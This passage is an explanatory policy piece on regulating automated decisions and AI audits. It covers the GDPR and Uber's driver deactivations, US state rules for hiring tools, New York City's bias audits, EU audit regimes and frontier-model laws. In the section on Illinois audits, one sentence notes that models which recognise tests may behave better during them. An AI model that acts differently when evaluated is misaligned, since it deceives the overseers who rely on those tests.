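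Article 26(11) of the Act separately requires notice when high-risk systems make decisions about people or assist with them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone this duty along with others for high-risk systems. Most of these duties now start in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so applicants may have trouble using it before then.

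### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 was for Uber's automated decisions about its drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the complaint covered the information Uber gave its drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The organisation was acting for 171 French drivers, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

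The Dutch authority's investigation covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software suspended some drivers it had flagged for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The authority found that no person had assessed these cases before the drivers lost their income from Uber, and that the company had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

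In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR. The law caps such fines at 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) calculates a cap of roughly €1.78 billion, based on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The regulator had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million over other parts of the French complaint.

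Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the authority had examined policies Uber discontinued years ago, and that the company now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal. Uber also says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and denies ever automating permanent deactivations. This denial contradicts the authority's factual account. Records of who looked at each case, and when, should help the court decide.

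The company objects to the size of the fine partly because, it says, few drivers were affected. Sterling reports that the company deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which puts the fine at about €6.5 million per driver. But that count excludes other years and everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, and regulators set fines by turnover so that large companies will notice them. The drivers get none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

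The drivers' case began with requests for information under the GDPR and took six years to produce a ruling on the deactivations. The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision leaves open how much would have been enough. The case might have been much harder if an employee had spent five seconds approving each deactivation.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training,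 weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. The final negotiations can begin only after that.

### One job application in Colorado and California

Two American states will start applying rules of this kind on 1 January 2027. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. California is adding regulations to its existing privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets of rules, which differ most in how much a computer must contribute to a decision before they apply.

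Colorado's law covers a system whose output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment, health care and insurance. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids California's rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

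Suppose an employer with annual revenue of $50 million has a warehouse in each state and advertises for a supervisor. Software reads 400 CVs and scores each applicant out of 100. One applicant gets 58, partly because the software misread her three years at a previous warehouse as three months, and the employer rejects her. Whether the rules apply depends on what happened between the score and the rejection.

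| How the employer used the score | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejected everyone below 60 | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| A recruiter approved the rejections after seeing only the scores | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| A recruiter who understood the score read the whole CV and could overrule it | Rules do not apply | Rules apply if the score affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor |
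| The software only converted the CVs to a standard layout | Rules do not apply | Rules do not apply |

California's rules apply only to employers that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

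Now suppose the software rejected the applicant by itself. In California the employer had to give her a notice, before or when it collected her data, describing how the system works, which kinds of information affect its output, and what part people play in the decision. Afterwards she can ask for the output and how the employer used it, and so learn about the 58. In Colorado the employer initially needs only to post a prominent public notice that it uses such a system. But after the rejection it must send her a plain-language account of the decision, the system's role in it, and her rights, even if she doesn't ask.

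In Colorado she can have the three months corrected to three years. She cannot have the 58 corrected, because that right does not cover scores, opinions or predictions. She can also have the decision reviewed by a trained person with the authority to override it. California generally requires a business to offer either a way to opt out of the automated system or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An exception covers tools used only to assess how well applicants could do a job, if the tool works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If the employer's software qualifies, the applicant in California could learn exactly how it scored her and still have no right under these rules to have the decision reconsidered.

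### The argument over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the new law on 6 October 2026. The rules would create a presumption that a score materially influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer could rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that its recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information.

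The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on its behalf that a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would still trigger the presumption, so the employer would have less reason to pay for a careful review. The statistical point is sound, because if the software and a recruiter each independently reject 90% of applicants, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

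A presumption that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if the party it burdens can easily disprove it. The presumption in the Post Office cases favoured the party that held the records. Colorado's draft instead burdens the employer, which knows what its recruiter read and for how long, while the applicant has no way to find out.

The Chamber also wants employers to have at least twelve months after the final rules are published before the duties apply. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The draft would make employers name each source of their data to applicants, including the data brokers that their vendors used, which the Chamber considers infeasible for businesses with many suppliers. Employers would also have to reveal final scores on request, which the Chamber says could help people work out a proprietary model's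 logic. One person's score of 58 reveals very little about a model, but thousands of applicants might learn a good deal by pooling their scores and CVs.

Privacy and consumer groups think the draft is too lenient. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed comments with two other organisations and testified at the hearing on 26 October. It called the proposals a positive step but warned that deployers could use many of them to keep avoiding responsibility. For example, if a recruiter's tick beside "I reviewed this application independently" is enough to rebut the presumption, any employer could avoid responsibility by adding that box to its forms.

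### Spain, Australia and public registers

Under Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, employers must tell each worker in writing that they use automated decision-making systems (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). If a system informs decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain the system's criteria and operating rules. New staff must receive this information before they start, while existing staff can ask for it and the employer has 30 working days to reply. The decree covers only employment relationships, generally those longer than four weeks, so applicants rejected by software must rely on the GDPR instead. Spain's data protection agency has separately told one company that it needs a risk assessment and genuine human review before it starts using an AI tool to screen applicants.

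From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program need not involve AI, and even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count. A decision can also be covered even if a human signs it. But the organisation only has to list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of data. A refused borrower could read that the bank uses software to assess loan applications without learning anything about her own. The change also gives her no general right to a human review.

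Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki started theirs in 2020, the Dutch national government followed in 2022, and Britain has a standard form on which public bodies describe their tools. A register can help journalists, researchers and lawyers most, because they can look up a system before anyone has complained about it and ask how the agency tested it. A person refused a benefit would have to know that the register exists and guess which entry concerned her. Agencies also write their own entries, so a system's absence from a register is weak evidence that nobody uses it. An agency could make the entries more useful by citing the relevant one in every decision letter.

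### Can the required review work?

Most of these laws treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. But if a machine is right 95% of the time and a reviewer checks every decision, she improves on it only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

Letting applicants appeal is more promising than reviewing every refusal, because people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused appeal and only 10% of the others do, the reviewer gets 25 wrong refusals and 95 right ones. To correct more mistakes than she makes, she now needs to be only 3.8 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. If she reverses 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, she corrects 15 mistakes and makes about 10. If she had reviewed all 1,000 refusals with the same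 skill, she would have corrected 30 mistakes and made 95.

Good explanations should improve the sorting. If a clear explanation dissuades half of the rightly refused appellants from appealing, the required ratio falls to 1.9. An appellant can also bring evidence that the model never had. But in this example 25 wrongly refused people never appeal, and they may well be those with the least time, confidence or command of the language.

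Review before the decision lacks these advantages, but it is the kind that can exempt a company from the rules. California's test covers the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority, but not whether she catches mistakes, so a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still agree with the software every time. If an employer gives a recruiter one working day to review 400 applications, she has 72 seconds for each. If a regulator accepts that she analysed them, the applicants also lose the notice and the explanation, which they would need to discover that the review was poor. The Court of Justice's approach in SCHUFA is harder to evade because it considers how strongly people draw on the score in practice. Australia's guidance also considers how far the decision-maker relies on the program.

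As models improve, reviewers will less often be better than the model at judging who will repay a loan, but they can still correct factual errors. A reviewer who sees from a bank statement that the applicant repaid her €20,000 debt can correct the record and run the model again, without having to predict defaults. But if the model overestimates the risk of lending to people who recently changed jobs, correcting one applicant's refusal doesn't help the others, and the explanation given to any one applicant is unlikely to reveal the pattern.

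## Laws and proposals that require audits

An auditor who examines thousands of a bank's loan decisions might find a pattern that no single rejected applicant could see. Some laws require companies to hire an outside auditor, while others let companies assess their own systems.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, most high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
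| Who examines the system | An auditor independent of the employer and the vendor | An independent audit firm | The company that developed it |
| Who pays | The employer or the vendor | The platform | The developer |
| Access | Not specified, but auditors normally use records of past decisions | All relevant data and premises | Complete, since the developer examines its own product |
| What the public sees | Each group's selection rate and ratio | The audit report and the platform's response, minus confidential parts | A database entry with the developer's declaration that the system complies |
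| After a bad result | Nothing under this law | The platform must follow the recommendations or justify refusing, and the European Commission can fine it for breaking the Act | The developer must fix the system before selling it |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor reports the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer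 must post the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group.

Many tools give applicants a score instead. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the recruiter interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

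Employers can also share an audit that pools their data, provided each one that has used the tool contributes its own records. For example, ten employers might each receive 100 applications from men and 100 from women. Nine of them pass 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth passes 50 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.4 at the tenth employer, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and all ten can post the pooled figure.

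New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city's rule illustrates the calculation with a tool that scores people for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. That is far below the four-fifths guideline, but the law would still allow an employer to use the tool if it posted these figures and notified its applicants. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the figures in a lawsuit. Illinois, by contrast, has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

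### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rule defines this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that weights the score at 40%, experience at 30% and an interview at 30% needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it changes the weights, which nobody outside the company can see, to 33%, 34% and 33%. Most applicants would still get the same result from the same model.

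To test what job seekers could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Across the whole sample, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

The other 95% of those employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may use them in ways the rule doesn't cover, and others may have posted a report where the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not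 represent employers of, say, warehouse staff.

A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found little more. They collected all the public audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a public audit.

The audits that employers did post looked good, with only 9 of the 386 ratios in the study by Wright and colleagues below 0.8. This could mean that the tools are fair, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups and taken it down before the students began. This is what we would expect if companies publish good results and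 hide bad ones, though the researchers say their data can't prove it.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The exception has a statistical justification, because a ratio based on six people means very little. But as a result, these applicants get no ratio under the law, however many years the employer uses the tool.

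### What happened when the state checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

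According to a bulletin from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. The students had the same problem. Enforcement that depends on complaints can't work if applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

A rough calculation suggests why an employer might risk not complying. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost about $547,500. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), the employer saves money by complying only if its chance of getting caught is above about 4%. Now suppose the city reviews one employer in 100 each year and, as in the Comptroller's comparison, notices one violation in 17. The chance of getting caught is then 1 in 1,700,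 and the expected penalty is about $320. Posting an audit with bad results could also invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fine.

The city would have to raise the maximum fine about 60-fold to make the expected penalty match the cost of the audit. It would be easier to check compliance more often and more thoroughly, for instance by demanding records of how recruiters use their scores. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

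### Outside auditors for platforms, self-assessment for AI

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. Coverage depends on the number of users, and the Commission publishes a list of the companies covered, so a company can't avoid the audit by changing how much weight it gives an algorithm.

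The first audit reports, most of them by large accounting firms, came out in late 2024. Many gave a negative overall opinion. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion about any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met nearly all of its duties gets the same opinion as one that met hardly any. To tell them apart, readers have to go through the findings on each duty, in reports that run to hundreds of pages.

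The auditors also had trouble with vague standards. They could easily check whether a platform had a public archive of its advertisements. But the Act requires measures against wider risks, such as harm to minors, to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", without specifying how effective. In some of the first audits, the platform supplied definitions or benchmarks for such terms, and the auditor checked the platform against them.

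The AI Act instead uses the approach the EU has long applied to products such as toys. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer does this itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. An outside body is involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products such as medical devices, where other EU laws already require one.

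Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and a developer who signs a false declaration risks a fine. But it can mislead even when the developer acts in good faith, as Epic's own tests of its sepsis model did, and it does not require anyone to run an outside test like the one in Michigan.

No one will learn soon how well it works for AI, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards developers are supposed to follow weren't ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

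### Disclosure laws for frontier models

American states began by requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that both laws rely on what developers say about themselves.

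In June 2026 Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported that a "Midwest locale", almost certainly Illinois, was considering what could become the country's strictest AI auditing rules. A few days earlier, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) had reported that the Illinois House had passed SB 315 unanimously and that Governor JB Pritzker was ready to sign it. He signed it on 6 July, and Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

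The Illinois audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts on 1 January 2028. The developer hires the auditor. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%.

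NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its own framework. Suppose a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to delay release if the model scores above a stated level. It could fail its audit by skipping a test. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" would find it hard to fail. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that every framework must address, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, but a developer still has a lot of room to decide how much to promise.

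A compliance audit has one advantage over testing the model. Models that recognise tests may behave better during them, but this doesn't affect whether the company's staff ran a test, recorded the result and followed the procedure afterwards. An auditor can check those steps from documents and interviews, though she can't establish this way whether the test was any good.

### Three proposals in Congress

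Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further than the states have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
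| California, SB 53 | In force | None required | No approval needed |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | None required | No approval needed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; audits start January 2028 | Yearly audit by an independent firm | No approval needed |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval |
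| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could block them |

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, since it contains no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, introduced in July 2026, would have required model cards (documents describing a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with stricter requirements for larger developers. The sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

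Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a company might use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It has one Republican backer, and the other two proposals have none.

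The proposals differ on who should evaluate AI models. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but a competitive market of independent verifiers could. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) doubts that a market is the obvious choice, because the industry would have to start from scratch to serve roughly five frontier developers, and the government might test their models faster and more independently. It adds that the strength of a rule requiring government review depends on the agency's staff and tools.

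The number of customers seems important. Thousands of companies buy financial audits, so an accounting firm can afford to lose a client more easily than an AI auditor with only three, each a fifth of the whole market. Government evaluators don't depend on clients, but they depend on politicians for their budgets and may struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

In September 2026 the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have set 31 December as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, with dates in January for control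 standards and board reviews. The accord is not legally binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, but it could still produce useful audits a year before Illinois does if the auditors get real access and publish what they find.

### Audit-washing

A company can use a weak audit to look responsible without changing anything. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which businesses exaggerate how green they are. On this view, a bad audit can be worse than none because it reassures people who might otherwise have asked questions.

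The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by making a company pay for outside assessments of its privacy programme. Goodman and Trehu give the example of Google, which submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. During the period it covered, courts had ruled against several of Google's services, and some rulings suggested the company had broken federal wiretapping law. Goodman and Trehu explain that such an assessment compares a company with its own goals, whereas an audit compares it with a standard that someone else has set.

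By that definition, much of what Illinois will require is closer to an assessment, and so were the parts of the European audits that used the platforms' own benchmarks. Such checks still have some use, because a company that breaks a published promise has misled people, and somebody ought to notice. But a headline saying that a developer "passed its safety audit" would suggest much more than that it had kept its promises.

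Their other main example was a thorough audit that led to little change. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from two outside lawyers. Their 89-page final report severely criticized the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, called it "the beginning of the journey" and said the company wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted, and nothing obliged it to. The auditors were independent and did what they were asked to do, so a stricter rule about conflicts of interest would not have helped. A duty to follow each recommendation or justify refusing, like the one in the Digital Services Act, might have helped somewhat.

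An audit should reassure people only if a worse system would have failed it. No system can fail an audit under Local Law 144, so a reader can learn something from the ratios but not from the fact that an audit took place.

### What financial auditors learned

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for more than a century, and investors have repeatedly found that these payments create a conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Andersen would have put both sums at risk if it had found serious faults. Enron collapsed the following year, and its accounts turned out to have hidden enormous debts.

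Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, no longer the managers whose figures are being audited. The Act also created a public board that inspects auditors.

AI laws have copied some of this. New York City disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits an audit firm to ten consecutive years with one platform. It also bars the firm from selling related services to the platform for a year before and a year after the audit. But New York City, Illinois and the EU all let the company choose its auditor and pay it directly.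 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that New York City largely lets auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, which makes it easier for a company to shop around for an undemanding one.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects what they report. In an experiment published in 2013, which Wright and colleagues cite, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory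 met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

A city could charge each vendor of hiring tools a fee and assign the auditors itself, at random. These audits would be harder to check than pollution inspections. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get roughly the same number, while two auditors of an AI system may reasonably choose different tests. A second auditor could still repeat the first one's tests if the first saved the inputs and outputs. With five frontier developers and a handful of qualified auditors, random assignment would help less, because every auditor would soon have worked for every developer.

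### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents of audit mandates point first to cost. An audit takes about the same amount of work however many people apply through a tool, so a $50,000 audit costs $50 per applicant for 1,000 applicants and 5 cents per applicant for a million. This would burden small firms most. Illinois avoids the problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. For hiring tools, a city or state could put the duty on vendors, who could spread the cost over all their customers. Local Law 144 instead puts it on employers, as Wright and colleagues note. Most employers rent their tools, and the vendor holds the model and the training data that a thorough auditor would want. If vendors had the duty, each employer would still need a cheap check of its own results. Otherwise, no one would detect the tenth employer in the pooled example.

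Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well, so a mandate would write bad methods into law. This objection has some merit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who build software for these audits, report problems with the data, the metrics and the choice of groups that Local Law 144 prescribes in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). A law that specifies its formula in detail is hard to improve. For frontier models, where methods change every few months, legislators might do better to set the goal and let a regulator update the tests.

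But standards might never mature if lawmakers wait for them before requiring audits, because auditors partly learn what to check from audits that went wrong. American law began to require audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, before the profession had agreed on basic procedures. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented around $20 million of assets, including stock in warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditors had followed the normal practice of the time and not checked the stock in person. Such checks became standard the next year.

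Companies also worry that audits will reveal confidential information. Even if auditors work on machines that prevent them from copying the model, a detailed public report might show attackers the model's weaknesses. The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove confidential passages from the published report but gives the Commission the full version. This protects secrets reasonably well, though it relies on the regulator to notice if a company marks embarrassing findings as confidential.

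An honest audit can be used in court against the company that paid for it. Wright and colleagues think this may be why some New York employers commissioned audits and then kept them private. Legislators could protect companies that publish their audits from lawsuits, but then a rejected applicant could not sue when there was evidence that the tool had treated her group badly. A narrower law might protect a company only from additional penalties, and only for a few months while it fixed the tool, so applicants could still sue for their losses. Companies would then have less reason to hide a bad result, but they would still have some, so a regulator would still need to look for unpublished audits.
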